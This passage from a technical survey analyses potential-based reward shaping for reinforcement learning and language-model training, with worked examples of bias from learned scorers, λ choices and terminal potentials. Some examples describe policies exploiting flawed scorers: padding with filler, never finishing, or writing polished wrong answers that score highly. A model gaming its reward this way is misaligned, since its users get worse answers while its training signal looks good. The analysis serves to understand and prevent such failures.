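| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.9 | 43.0 | 23.1 | 29.3 |
| MuSiQue | 8.9 | 17.1 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Bamboogle | 35.4 | 36.8 | 9.6 | 20.8 |
| Average | 37.3 | 41.7 | 30.2 | 33.6 |

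The average gain for the larger model is 4.4 points, or about 12% of PPO's score. Most of it comes from three of the four benchmarks that require combining several facts (the last four in the table). On the other three, the gain is around 1 point or nothing. Across five models from two families, the relative gain ranged from 7% to 34%, with about 12% more computation. Each result is a single figure, with no spread over repeated runs. PPO's performance also drifted late in training, so some of the advantage comes from greater stability.

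The reason TIPS works is less clear. Xie and colleagues set both λ and γ to 1 and assume a final potential of zero, which makes their proof of invariance sound. But the proof also shows that the reward-to-go of every token in a turn changes by −αΦ, where Φ is the potential before the turn, so the turn's own information gain cancels out of its credit. An exact value function would absorb the remaining shift, and training would proceed as if there were no shaping. The gains must then come from lower noise while the value function is still inaccurate, or from training that doesn't meet the proof's assumptions.

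According to the proof, subtracting a constant from Φ can always make the final potential zero. This would work if all episodes ended with the same potential, but they end with different evidence, and subtracting a constant doesn't remove the resulting differences in potential. The published scoring pseudocode has no step that sets the last potential to zero. If the training code doesn't either, each episode keeps α[Φ(end) − Φ(start)]. This term could well speed up learning, but it changes the objective by rewarding the model for gathering good evidence even when its answer is wrong.

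Results depended heavily on the teacher. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 29.0% when its teacher was Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another family. This was well below PPO without shaping. It averaged 30.0% when the teacher was a smaller model already trained with TIPS. Xie and colleagues conclude that a teacher's similarity to the policy matters more than its strength. Under the theorem's premises, a bad teacher can only add noise, so either the noise was severe or part of the potential remained in the return, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

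The teacher and the policy become less similar as the policy learns. Keeping the first teacher for all 500 updates still worked better than PPO, but replacing it about every 200 updates worked best. Even a new teacher makes mistakes. In one episode, a well-aimed query returned a passage containing the right answer, *Watchmen*, but received a small negative reward. A variant that rewarded only new highs in the potential and ignored falls averaged 35.2%, worse than no shaping.

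Other methods take the probability from the policy itself. Wang's *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* rewards each turn for the change in the probability the policy assigns to the right answer. *IG-Search* (2026) uses information gain to adjust the advantages of the tokens in each search query, which gives GRPO a training signal even when every sampled answer is wrong. It averaged 43.0% with a 3-billion-parameter model on seven question-answering benchmarks, 1.6 points above the best method that scored only whole episodes. Because *IG-Search* adjusts the advantages of selected tokens directly, the cancellation argument doesn't cover it.

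### Rankings from language and vision-language models

Robot and game tasks often have no answer text whose probability a model could compute. Hounwanou and colleagues ask a language model to rate progress on a scale, but asking for comparisons is more common. In the Carnegie Mellon University master's thesis *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, Lin (2025) asks a language model which of two consecutive states is closer to the goal. Lin then trains a network to give each state a score that fits these rankings, and uses the change in score as the reward.

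Lin's main result is that inconsistent rankings flatten the potential. Suppose the language model compares the same two states many times and ranks the first higher in a share c of the answers. For that pair alone, the training loss is lowest when the scores differ by ln(c/(1 − c)), which is 2.2 if c is 90%, 0.4 if it is 60%, and 0 if it is 50%. When the answers are evenly split, moving between the states therefore earns nothing. Lin shows this with heat maps of a small grid world with locked doors. Consistent, correct rankings produce a smooth slope towards the goal. When the rankings in one region are evenly split, that region becomes flat but the slope remains elsewhere.

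In the hardest grid world, GPT-4's rankings were 99% accurate, while those of the much smaller Llama 3 8B were 58% accurate. With one query per pair, agents trained on the two weakest models' rankings failed in both versions with locked doors. In a simulation where each ranking had only a 60% chance of being correct, ten queries per pair raised average performance from zero to nearly optimal, because the simulated errors were independent and averaged out. Repeating a query doesn't correct an error that the language model makes every time, because c is then close to 100% for the wrong state and the potential slopes steeply in the wrong direction.

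Flattening also protects less than invariance does. Lin's task reward consists of score differences and a small penalty for each step, so the theorem has no separate base reward to preserve. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* raises this objection and warns that the method can learn suboptimal policies.

That paper trains its potential on comparisons between camera images, but adds the shaping to a reward for completing the task and sets the final potential to zero. Its seven tasks involve a simulated robot arm, with actions such as opening doors and pressing buttons. The labels came from small vision-language models and were between 48% and 75% accurate, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the same image. On four of the tasks, the labeller chose whichever image came second in at least 80% of comparisons. Repeating a comparison in the same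 order would repeat this error, while presenting the images in both orders would produce the kind of contradiction that Lin's method flattens.

The robot experiments are a fairly direct test of whether bad labels do less harm in a potential than in a reward. Adding the learned score directly to the task reward interfered with learning on three of the five tasks in the main comparison. Using it as a potential beat the unshaped reward on all five. The paper also replaced the labeller with an artificial one that got every comparison wrong. Over 20 runs, these agents learned more slowly at first than agents without shaping, but they still learned the task and ended up ahead. The paper suggests that even a misleading potential may have made them explore more.

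### Five kinds of error

The table shows five errors applied to the 17 × 6 example, where the true chance of success is 0.5 at the prompt, 0.8 after splitting and 0.2 after guessing. Finished answers have a potential of zero and γ is 1.

| Error in the potential | Φ at prompt | Φ after split | Φ after guess | Immediate lead of splitting | Total shaping, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.6 | −0.5 |
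| Constant offset of 5 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.2 | +0.6 | −5.5 |
| Scale 10 times too large | 5 | 8 | 2 | +6 | −5 |
| Random noise | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| Preference for short, confident lines | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Failure on unfamiliar text | 0.5 | 0.8 | 9 | −8.2 | −0.5 |

In every row, shaping adds the same total whichever first step the model takes, so none of the five errors changes the optimal policy when the theorem's premises hold. The column for the immediate lead shows what happens if training counts only the current step's shaping reward. An offset then makes no difference to the first step. A wrong scale keeps the steps in the same order but can make the shaping reward outweigh the base reward. The last two errors make the worse step look better.

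Random noise can make a language model rate the same state differently on two occasions. If the training program stores the first rating and uses it both when the agent enters the state and when it leaves, the error cancels exactly. If the program queries the model again when the agent leaves, the difference between the two ratings stays in the return. That difference averages to zero, so it doesn't favour any policy, but it makes learning noisier.

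A systematic preference is harder to notice because the scorer applies it consistently. In one of Lin's experiments, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling, and language models were prompted to pick which of two states had the higher speed. The weaker models' rankings ended up rewarding faster movement for its own sake.

Failure on unfamiliar states is the error most likely to produce extreme values like the 9 in the table, and it becomes more common as fine-tuning changes the policy.

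### Guarantee or guide

Papers that use learned potentials disagree about how much the theorem guarantees for their methods. The conference abstract of *TIPS* claims "policy-invariant guidance", and the vision-language paper and Hounwanou and colleagues also claim policy invariance. The vision-language paper has the strongest case because it keeps the task reward and explicitly sets the final potential to zero.

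The Lean paper is more cautious, calling its ideal potential a "normative model" and claiming no guarantee from it. This potential would be the probability that an unfinished proof can still become a valid one, which rises with each sound command and drops to zero at the first error. Nobody knows this probability, so the paper uses three fixed scores: 1 for every command in a successful proof, −0.05 for commands before the first error in a failed proof, and −0.1 from the error onwards.

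This caution is justified because the step scores don't come from a potential in the theorem's sense, which has one value per state. The paper shows that for any single proof, we can set the final potential to zero and work backwards to potentials whose differences equal the step scores. But the starting state's potential then depends on how the proof ends. It is −2 for a successful proof of two commands and +0.15 for one that fails at the second command.

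The training method also gives each command only its own score, without the scores of later commands. Giving each command the full reward-to-go, which includes those later scores, worked worse. With 64 attempts per problem, the main method solved 59.2% of MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, compared with 57.5% using the full reward-to-go and 57.9% using plain GRPO, which rewards only the final result. On ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, the main method and plain GRPO tied at 19%.

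## How approximation error becomes bias

By the invariance theorem, errors in a potential are harmless when every step receives the full reward-to-go. In the Lean experiments, however, training worked better when each proof command received only its own score, and Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards also leave out later steps. This conflict arises because the full reward-to-go cancels a potential's useful information along with its errors. When later rewards are left out or replaced with estimates, the potential can guide the policy, but its errors can also bias it.

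### Full credit leaves only a baseline

When λ is 1 and there is no learned value function, the potential is only a baseline, so it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves a matching result for language models. It treats each token's log-probability under a model fine-tuned on demonstrations as a shaped reward. With γ at 1 and full returns, training on this reward has the same expected gradient as training on the underlying unshaped reward.

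This limits good potentials as much as bad ones. Suppose a scorer correctly rates one way of starting a proof as promising, but the model can't yet finish a proof from any start. After every first line, the reward-to-go is 0 and the shaping term is −Φ(prompt), so on average, training doesn't favor the promising start.

The potential can still reduce the variance of the gradient estimate, but even a perfect one can increase it. *ABC* (2026) gives an example with two actions that earn 1 and 0. If the policy chooses the better action with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p)³ without a baseline and p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)² with the exact value function as the baseline. The baseline therefore reduces the variance when p is below 2/3 and increases it when p is above 2/3. At p = 0.9, the variance is 64 times higher with the baseline, because the rare bad action then causes a large update instead of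 none.

### Shaping inside generalized advantage estimation

Many training programs use a critic, a value function learned alongside the policy, to shorten the wait for reward. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, introduced the usual way of doing this. For a critic V̂, they define

δₜ = rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

and estimate the advantage of the action at step t as

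Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Each δ is the base reward plus a shaping reward, with the critic V̂ as the potential. Schulman and colleagues therefore describe the method as shaping the rewards with V̂ and then summing them with a discount of γλ, which is steeper than γ.

The steeper discount makes sense if the critic is exact. In the 17 × 6 example, splitting the product raises the value from 0.5 to 0.8, so it immediately earns a shaped reward of 0.3. The rest of the answer earns 0.2 if correct, which happens 80% of the time, and −0.8 if wrong. These later rewards average zero, so they contain no information about whether splitting was a good idea, and leaving them out removes only noise.

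If the critic is wrong, later rewards include a correction for its error. For example, if it overrates the state after a step, the reward for that step is too high and later rewards are lower to compensate. A steep discount counts the full excess but only part of the later correction. Schulman and colleagues show that λ = 1 adds no bias however inaccurate the critic is, while a smaller λ adds bias unless the critic is exact.

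### The size of the bias

Schulman and colleagues don't give a formula for this bias in terms of the critic's error, but we can derive one from their equations. Let a learned potential take the critic's place, and write it as Φ = V + e, where V is the current policy's value function and e is the error. Every δ then contains an extra γe(next state) − e(current state). Adding these up with the discount γλ gives

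Σₗ (γλ)ˡ [γe(sₜ₊ₗ₊₁) − e(sₜ₊ₗ)] = −e(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ) Σₗ (γλ)ˡ e(sₜ₊ₗ₊₁),

where l runs from 0. The error at each later state appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. The departure term is λ times as large as the arrival term, so a fraction 1 − λ of the arrival term remains.

The part of the estimate that uses the true V averages to the true advantage A(s, a). The expected credit for taking action a in state s is therefore

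A(s, a) − e(s) + γ(1 − λ) Σₗ (γλ)ˡ E[e(sₜ₊ₗ₊₁) | s, a].

The term −e(s) is the same for every action, so it is only a baseline. The last term is the bias. It vanishes if λ = 1 or e = 0, and it has no effect on the gradient if all actions lead to the same expected errors.

A constant error can therefore favour longer or shorter answers. Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is too high by c at every unfinished state and correctly zero at the end. A step that leads to n more unfinished states then gets an extra c(1 − λⁿ), which grows with n and so favours longer answers. If the potential is too low, the error favours finishing early.

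The formula also shows that the same λ can be a cautious choice in one training program and a risky one in another. With γ at 1 and a single reward at the end, the reward has a weight of λⁿ in the first step's credit, where n is the number of steps after the first. The potentials of later states make up the rest. With λ at 0.95, the weight is 57% for a solution with 12 reasoning steps. If each of 500 tokens counts as a step, the weight is less than one part in a hundred billion, so the first token's credit depends almost entirely on the potential. Even with λ at 0.99, the weight is only 0.7%. This is a good reason for the common choice of λ = 1 in language-model training.

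### An overrated first step

For an invented example, suppose a model can start an answer with step a or step b, and then takes one more step to finish. Its true chance of success is 0.6 after a and 0.5 after b. A learned potential rates these states at 0.55 and 0.75, so its errors are −0.05 and +0.25. With γ at 1, and leaving out the potential of the prompt because it is the same for both, the expected credits are

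- 0.6 − 0.05(1 − λ) for step a
- 0.5 + 0.25(1 − λ) for step b.

| λ | Credit for a | Credit for b | Lead of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | +0.100 |
| 0.95 | 0.598 | 0.513 | +0.085 |
| 2/3 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.625 | −0.050 |
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.750 | −0.200 |

Training favors b when λ is below 2/3. More data wouldn't help, because these values are already averages over unlimited episodes. The potential has the same errors in every row, but they have no effect under the full reward-to-go.

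Even when λ is above 2/3, the bias matters if training penalises drift from a reference model. Suppose the reference model chooses a and b equally often, the penalty coefficient β is 0.1 and the last step stays as it is. The best policy then chooses a 73% of the time, but training with λ at 0.95 pushes the policy towards 70%.

Some methods truncate credit without an explicit λ. *PGPO* (2026), a method for language agents that act over many turns, estimates potentials from group statistics and turns their one-step differences into an advantage signal. DenseGRPO similarly credits single denoising steps in image models. In the example, Setlur and colleagues' rule, which weights each step's own progress by α, credits step a with 0.6 + 0.55α and step b with 0.5 + 0.75α, so b gets more credit once α exceeds 0.5. Keeping the base reward in the sum therefore isn't enough to prevent bias if the later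 terms that would cancel the progress bonus are missing.

### When a critic absorbs the potential

So far the potential has taken the critic's place, but many programs add shaping rewards from a fixed potential and also train a critic C on the shaped rewards. Each δ then depends on Φ and C only through their sum, so the error that matters is e = Φ + C − V. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* points out that if the critic learns V − Φ exactly, the advantage estimates are the same as without shaping, for any λ. Both the potential's errors and its guidance therefore last only until the critic has learned V − Φ.

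The learner's first guess at the values is the potential plus the critic's initial estimates. If the critic starts at zero, the first guess is the potential itself, as Wiewiora proved for Q-learning. This explains why some of Müller and Kudenko's agents failed even with the optimal value function as the potential. Their initial estimates were all 1, so they in effect began with values that were too high by 1 everywhere except at the end of the episode. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites earlier work for the related claim that, when agents usually take the best-looking action and occasionally a random one, learning speed depends on how optimistic the initial estimates are relative to the potential.

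Hounwanou and colleagues write that a poor potential "can only slow learning, not corrupt the fixed point". This is true of the shaped task's optimal policies, but their framework specifies PPO with generalized advantage estimation, for which the claim also requires λ = 1 or a critic that learns to offset the potential's errors. Their numerical check did not test this requirement, because it involved neither a critic nor a choice of λ.

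### Evidence from PPO and from bootstrapped learners

In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) used soft actor-critic (SAC) rather than PPO, because PPO's multi-step returns tend to cancel the intermediate shaping terms. SAC learns action values by bootstrapping, which means it updates each estimate towards the immediate reward plus its own estimate for the next state. The simulated robots lacked some sensor readings that were available to the agents in the recorded training data. Juliani et al. used this data to learn a potential designed to be an upper bound on the optimal value.

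Over 18 test settings, SAC with this potential averaged 1.29 times the score of SAC without shaping. With a potential from a standard method that ignores the missing readings, the average ratio was 0.85. The potential's quality therefore seems to affect whether shaping helps or hurts a bootstrapped learner. The size of the gain is less certain, because one setting accounts for more than half of it, the median ratio was 1.09, and each setting had only five runs.

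In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) trained PPO to act as a broker in a trading game whose optimal strategy is known exactly. They set γ to 1 and λ to 0.99 and used the optimal value function as the potential. The average payoff rose by 1.57 (95% interval −5.00 to 8.14), with improvements in three of five runs. We would expect this if shaping mostly cancels, but the interval is too wide to exclude a useful gain or a real loss.

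However, cancellation in PPO is often incomplete. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* tested PPO with λ = 0.95 on small grids where an agent must find the one opening in a line of lava. The agent saw only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 area. The table shows the average success rate over training, with ten runs per entry.

| Potential | 7-by-7 view | 5-by-5 view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 |
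| Straight-line distance to the goal | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shortest path around the lava | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The shortest-path potential clearly helped, while the differences between the straight-line potential and no shaping were within the noise. On a similar grid with a wall instead of lava, the straight-line potential lowered the average from 0.94 to 0.82 with the smaller view.

A plausible reason the shaping didn't cancel is that the critic observed only part of the map, while the potential used the whole map. The critic therefore could not compute V − Φ from its observations. The program also rescaled rewards during training, which makes the cancellation only approximate. The paper did not test these explanations separately.

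The lava deaths show what happens before the critic has learned much. The potential was −1 at the start and rose to 0 at the goal, but it was also 0 in the lava, because falling in ended the episode. About halfway along, stepping into the lava earned a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Dying and reaching the goal earned the same discounted shaping total over a whole episode, but with the straight-line potential and the larger view, the share of early training episodes that ended in lava rose from 23% to 53%. This fits the bias formula, because an untrained critic's estimates are close to zero, so the potential makes unfinished states look worse than they are and favours ending the episode.

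### Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning

Plain shaping doesn't tell the learner that it can look less far ahead. Even if the potential is the optimal value function, so that the best action is visible one step ahead, an ordinary algorithm still tries to work out the long-term consequences of each action. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, shorten the horizon deliberately. They start from a heuristic h, which is a guess at the optimal value function V*, and replace the reward and the discount with

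r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1 − λ)γ E[h(s′)] and γ̃ = λγ.

At λ = 1 this is the original task, and at λ = 0 the agent considers only the next state's score. Cheng and colleagues show that the new task is equivalent to shaping with h and then lowering the discount from γ to λγ. The method therefore resembles generalized advantage estimation, except that h is meant to approximate the value of the best policy instead of the current one.

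Their main theorem says how far a policy π falls short of the best policy in the original task. The shortfall is exactly the sum of a regret and a bias:

Regret = λ[Ṽ*(d₀) − Ṽ^π(d₀)] + (1 − λ)/(1 − γ) · [Ṽ*(d^π) − Ṽ^π(d^π)]

Bias = [V*(d₀) − Ṽ*(d₀)] + γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ) · E[h(s′) − Ṽ*(s′)]

A tilde marks values in the shortened task, d₀ is the distribution of starting states, and d^π is the distribution of states that π visits. The expectation is over the states that follow the ones π visits. The regret measures how poorly π solves the shortened task. A smaller λ makes that task easier to learn from limited experience, but it makes errors in h affect the bias more. The bias is zero if λ = 1 or h = V*.

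Cheng and colleagues first bound the bias using the largest error in h. If adding some constant to h brings it within ε of V* at every state, the bias is at most ε[(1 − λγ)/(1 − γ)]². With γ = 0.99, this bound is about 35ε at λ = 0.95 and 10,000ε at λ = 0. The constant does not affect the bias here because it applies to every state of an endless task. In text generation, an offset applied only to unfinished answers can still favour longer or shorter ones.

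A learned scorer is unlikely to be accurate on every possible text, so their second condition is more useful. They call a heuristic improvable if, at every state,

maxₐ { r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] } ≥ h(s).

A heuristic is improvable if, from every state, some action gives a reward and next score that together are at least as good as the current score. Such a heuristic never exceeds the optimal value of the shortened task, so the second part of the bias can't be positive. The remaining bias is at most (1 − λ)γ times a discounted sum of V* − h along the best policy's path. A useful heuristic therefore must not overestimate the value of any state, but it needs to be accurate only on the states that the best policy visits.

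In the example with steps a and b, the score of 0.75 for b breaks the condition if the model cannot achieve more than a 0.5 chance of success from b. Lowering the score to 0.5 satisfies the condition, and training then prefers a at every λ. Scores of 0.3 for a and 0.5 for b are also both improvable, but training prefers b when λ is below 2/3 because the potential underrates a, the better step.

The value function of any policy, even a bad one, is improvable. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of ten states, where the value function of a policy that moved at random was a better heuristic than that of a short-sighted policy with a higher return, because its ranking of the states was closer to the optimal value function's.

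Juliani and colleagues succeeded with optimistic scores rather than cautious ones, probably because the two methods use the scores differently. In ordinary shaping with a learned critic, the score is a first guess, and experience corrects high guesses more reliably than low ones. When a heuristic stands in for later rewards at a fixed λ, the agent never fully corrects an overestimate, so caution is safer.

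In robot simulations with 30 runs per method, Cheng and colleagues found that SAC did worse with ordinary shaping than without it. They attribute this partly to SAC's sensitivity to the scale of the rewards, which shaping changed. Shortening the horizon with the same kind of heuristic sped up learning, although the gain was small in one task and the final policy may have been worse in another. On a one-legged hopping robot, the best setting kept λ near 0.95, and performance fell when they raised it above 0.98, so at least part of the gain on this task came from the shorter horizon.

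### When some bias is worth its lower variance

An unbiased estimate isn't much help if it is too noisy to use within the training budget. Schulman and colleagues consider bias a more serious problem than noise, since unlimited data doesn't remove it, but their best results came from accepting some bias. The best values of λ were between 0.92 and 0.99 for balancing a pole and between 0.96 and 0.99 for teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. For a robot learning to stand up, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well. They found that λ = 0 caused too much bias and performed poorly.

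Those experiments retrained the critic after every batch on data from the latest policy, which should have kept its errors small on the states that mattered. A frozen reward model isn't corrected this way. How accurate it must be depends on the amount of data and on which errors it makes, as we can calculate for steps a and b. Suppose the training program samples 50 episodes that begin with a and 50 that begin with b, then compares their average credits. The table gives the approximate chance that a, the better step, has the higher average.

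| Potential after a and b | λ = 1 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: 0.60 and 0.50 | 84% | 87% | 98% |
| Right order, gap too small: 0.56 and 0.54 | 84% | 85% | 89% |
| Wrong order: 0.55 and 0.75 | 84% | 78% | 16% |

A smaller λ makes the credit less noisy because it gives the random final result less weight. In this example, that makes the correct choice more likely whenever the potential ranks the two steps correctly, even if its values are wrong. If the ranking is wrong, every reduction in λ makes the correct choice less likely. With 5,000 episodes for each step, training at λ = 1 picks step a almost every time whatever the potential, so lowering λ can help very little. With the same number of episodes, the wrong ranking and λ = 0.5, training picks step b almost every time.

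Bias can also be useful apart from reducing noise. The formula measures error against the value of the current policy, so a potential that equals the optimal value function counts as wrong until the policy is optimal. When the model couldn't finish a proof from any start, the full reward-to-go did not favor the promising one. If λ is below 1, the scorer's higher rating does favor it. Preferring that start doesn't reduce the reward while every start fails, and it increases the reward if the model later learns to finish the proof. Setlur and colleagues' helper policies can guide a weaker model in the same way.

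The case for accepting bias is therefore strongest early in training, when successes are rare and the potential ranks the available steps better than a small sample of outcomes does. The case weakens as data accumulates, and it fails if the policy starts producing texts that the potential ranks wrongly. Cheng and colleagues start with a smaller λ and raise it towards 1, so that the heuristic guides early learning and the final policy is optimized for the original task.

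Gupta and colleagues instead use a second optimisation loop to adjust the weight of the extra reward, and judge the resulting policy by the base reward alone. The loop can reduce the weight to zero if the extra reward leads to worse policies. This method lets the extra reward change the direction of learning, but it loses automatic invariance and needs enough base-reward data to detect when that direction is wrong.

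## Endpoints, changing potentials and rescaled rewards

Choosing a λ below 1 deliberately lets the potential influence what the policy learns, but a training program can also introduce this influence by accident. The shaping terms cancel only if the program subtracts at each state exactly what it added there and leaves no remainder at the end. Ordinary decisions about where an answer ends, which version of the scorer to query and how to normalise rewards can prevent this, even when every action receives the full reward-to-go.

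### Potentials left over at the end

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out that the final potential can still favour one policy over another after the intermediate terms cancel, because the policy's actions affect where the episode ends. Grześ (2017) proposed setting the potential to zero at the last step of every episode, whatever score the final state would otherwise get.

If the final potential is not set to zero, a wrong answer can earn a higher return than a correct one. Suppose γ is 1 and a terse, correct answer has a base reward of 1, while a polished, wrong answer to the same question has a base reward of 0. The scorer rates the finished texts at 0.2 and 0.9, respectively. If w is the weight on the potential, their returns are 1 + 0.2w and 0.9w, apart from a term for the prompt that both share. The wrong answer has the higher return once w exceeds 1/0.7, or about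 1.43. With final potentials of zero, the correct answer's return is higher by 1 at any weight.

A smaller weight still makes the best policy less accurate if training penalises drift from a reference model. At w = 1, the correct answer's lead in reward shrinks from 1 to 0.3. If there are only two answers, the reference model assigns them equal probability and the penalty coefficient β is 0.5, the best policy gives the correct answer 65% of the time instead of 88%.

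The leftover term in effect adds the scorer's rating of the finished answer to the base reward. Some designers may want that, but the theorem's guarantee no longer holds, so the scorer's errors can change which policy is optimal.

Yang's proof for the capacitor-placing program overlooks this. It compares two episodes with the same first and last states and concludes that shaping adds the same amount to both. But the base reward depends only on the finished layout, so those two episodes already have the same base reward. The program has to choose between different layouts, and among these the shaping favours capacitors that are close to the measuring point and spread apart. This preference seems to have helped. On the larger grid, shaping improved the average cost from −15.70 to −17.40, where lower is better. That is good evidence for the physical rule of thumb behind the potential, but not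 for policy invariance.

Giving every finished answer the same non-zero potential can also distort the objective if γ is below 1 and answers differ in length. With a final potential of 1 and γ at 0.99, the discounted final potential is 0.90 for a 10-step answer and 0.37 for a 100-step answer, which favours finishing early.

The zero rule can make individual step rewards look wrong. In an example from *Reward Machines* (2020), an agent on its way to fetch coffee gets a shaping reward of 0.9 for breaking a decoration, which ends the episode in failure. Potentials before the end are negative in this example, so any ending, good or bad, raises the potential to zero. The paper explains that the theorem doesn't allow bad endings to have a lower potential. Positive potentials cause the reverse problem, because even reaching the goal makes the potential drop to zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward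 Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* therefore caps its learned potential at 0.9, just below the goal reward of 1, so that reaching the goal still brings a positive reward. The theorem doesn't require this cap, but the cap helps a learner that can't yet look far ahead.

There is also an argument for deliberately keeping the final potential. If the only base reward is for reaching a goal, the zero rule gives every failed attempt from the same start the same shaped return. The objection in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) is that the agent's returns then don't reflect how close it came. If the program keeps the final potential, two failures from the same start that end at potentials of 0.1 and 0.6 get returns that differ by 0.5. The paper keeps it, which gives up the guarantee but has a stronger effect on learning speed. Keeping it would also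 provide a training signal for a language model that fails every attempt at a hard problem, but the model might learn to write failures that the scorer rates highly.

### Answers cut off at a length limit

Müller and Kudenko stress that the potential must also be zero at the end of episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps. This applies to language models because training programs cut off answers that reach a maximum length. A program that zeroes the potential only when the model ends its own answer mistakenly leaves a cut-off answer with its last rating instead of zero.

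Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right if it finishes now, the scorer rates its unfinished text at 0.7, and γ is 1. Finishing is worth 0.6 on average. Writing more text with the same rating until the program cuts it off is worth 0.7, so the best policy never finishes. Setting the potential to zero at the cutoff makes writing until then worth nothing.

For text, this correction fits the original theorem because an answer of maximum length is itself a state and can have its own potential. A robot's state usually doesn't include the time. According to *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the potential then effectively depends on time as well, with its usual value at every step except the last.

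Some programs treat a time limit as an interruption and add a critic's estimate of the rewards that would have followed. In that case, the potential should keep its value at the state where the episode was cut off, because a critic trained on shaped rewards estimates V − Φ, which already subtracts the potential that the last step added.

### Leaving out the discount

An easy mistake is to write the shaping reward as Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the reward at every step. With γ = 0.99 and Φ(s′) = 0.8, the extra reward is only 0.008 per step, but it can accumulate.

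Suppose a model again has a 60% chance of being right if it finishes, but the scorer rates its text too high, at 0.8. It can finish now, or first write 100 steps of filler that change neither number. The table gives the expected return from this point when the final potential is zero.

| Reward | Finish now | Finish after 100 steps of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward only | 0.600 | 0.220 |
| With γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | −0.200 | −0.580 |
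| With Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | −0.200 | −0.073 |

Under the correct formula, delay lowers the return by 0.38, exactly as it does without shaping. Under the plain difference, filler earns zero reward and finishing brings an expected loss of 0.2, so the model does better by postponing the finish and best by never finishing. This reversal happens whenever the rating exceeds the true chance of success. If the scorer underrates the text, the model still does best to finish at once, but delay lowers its return by less than it should.

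The two formulas are identical when γ is 1, so this error doesn't occur in most language model training. It is more likely in game and robot tasks, where discounting is normal. Wang and colleagues trained their grid-puzzle agents with γ = 0.99, and they cite the missing discount correction as one reason their generated rewards carry no guarantee.

### Scorers that change during training

Developers often retrain a reward model as the policy improves, which the original proof doesn't cover. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, identified the assumption of a fixed potential as a limitation of earlier proofs and extended the guarantee to potentials that change. Their shaping reward is

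F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrives at s and s′. The rule is the same as for a noisy scorer: the program has to store each state's score on arrival and subtract that score when the agent leaves. The final potential must still be zero.

Suppose the program instead scores the state again on departure, and an update has raised a half-finished answer's score from 0.5 to 0.7 since arrival. The episode then loses 0.2 for passing through that state. If the update had lowered the score, the episode would have gained reward. Changing the potential's weight mid-episode causes the same error.

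Many language-model programs generate complete answers first and score them afterwards, so they can meet the condition by using one version of the scorer for each answer. Updating the scorer between batches then leaves each batch with the same best policy as the base reward, but it can still disturb learning. A critic that has learned V − Φ for the old scorer is off by the difference between the two scorers. By the formula for approximation error, this biases the credit when λ is below 1, until the critic adjusts to the new scorer.

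Updating the scorer can also distort comparisons between answers. Suppose an update raises the prompt's score from 0.5 to 0.7, and the program scores half of the answers to that prompt with the old version and the rest with the new one. Shaping lowers the returns of the first half by 0.5 and those of the second half by 0.7. GRPO would then treat the second half as worse, although the 0.2 gap has nothing to do with the answers. Scoring the whole group with one version avoids this.

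Algorithms that reuse stored experience must also choose which potentials to recompute. Bahrpeyma distinguishes between recomputing both potentials in a stored step and recomputing only one. Suppose the old scorer rated a prompt at 0.3 and the first line of the answer at 0.5, while the new scorer rates them at 0.6 and 0.9. The second line finishes the answer.

| Scores used | First line | Second line | Total shaping |
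|---|---|---|---|
| Old scorer throughout | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| New scorer throughout | +0.3 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| New on arrival, old on departure | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.1 |

In the first two rows, the total depends only on the prompt. In the last row, it includes the 0.4 increase in the first line's score, so training favours lines that the new scorer rates higher than the old one did.

The vision-language paper retrains its potential during learning, recomputes the stored rewards and cites Devlin and Kudenko's result for its guarantee. Bahrpeyma objects that the description doesn't make clear which kind of recomputation it uses. The natural reading is that it recomputes both potentials. Then the original theorem applies to each version of the potential separately, and the learner faces a series of tasks with the same best policies but different values. Storing the original scores would match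 Devlin and Kudenko's condition, but the learner's targets would still mix scores from many versions. PPO and GRPO mostly avoid this choice because they train on recent data and then discard it.

### Turning advice about actions into a potential

It is often easier to say which action is good than to give every state a score. An extension of shaping from 2003 therefore lets the potential depend on the action as well:

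F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a).

The shaped value of an action is now Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a). Because Φ(s, a) can differ between actions in the same state, the agent has to add it back before comparing them.

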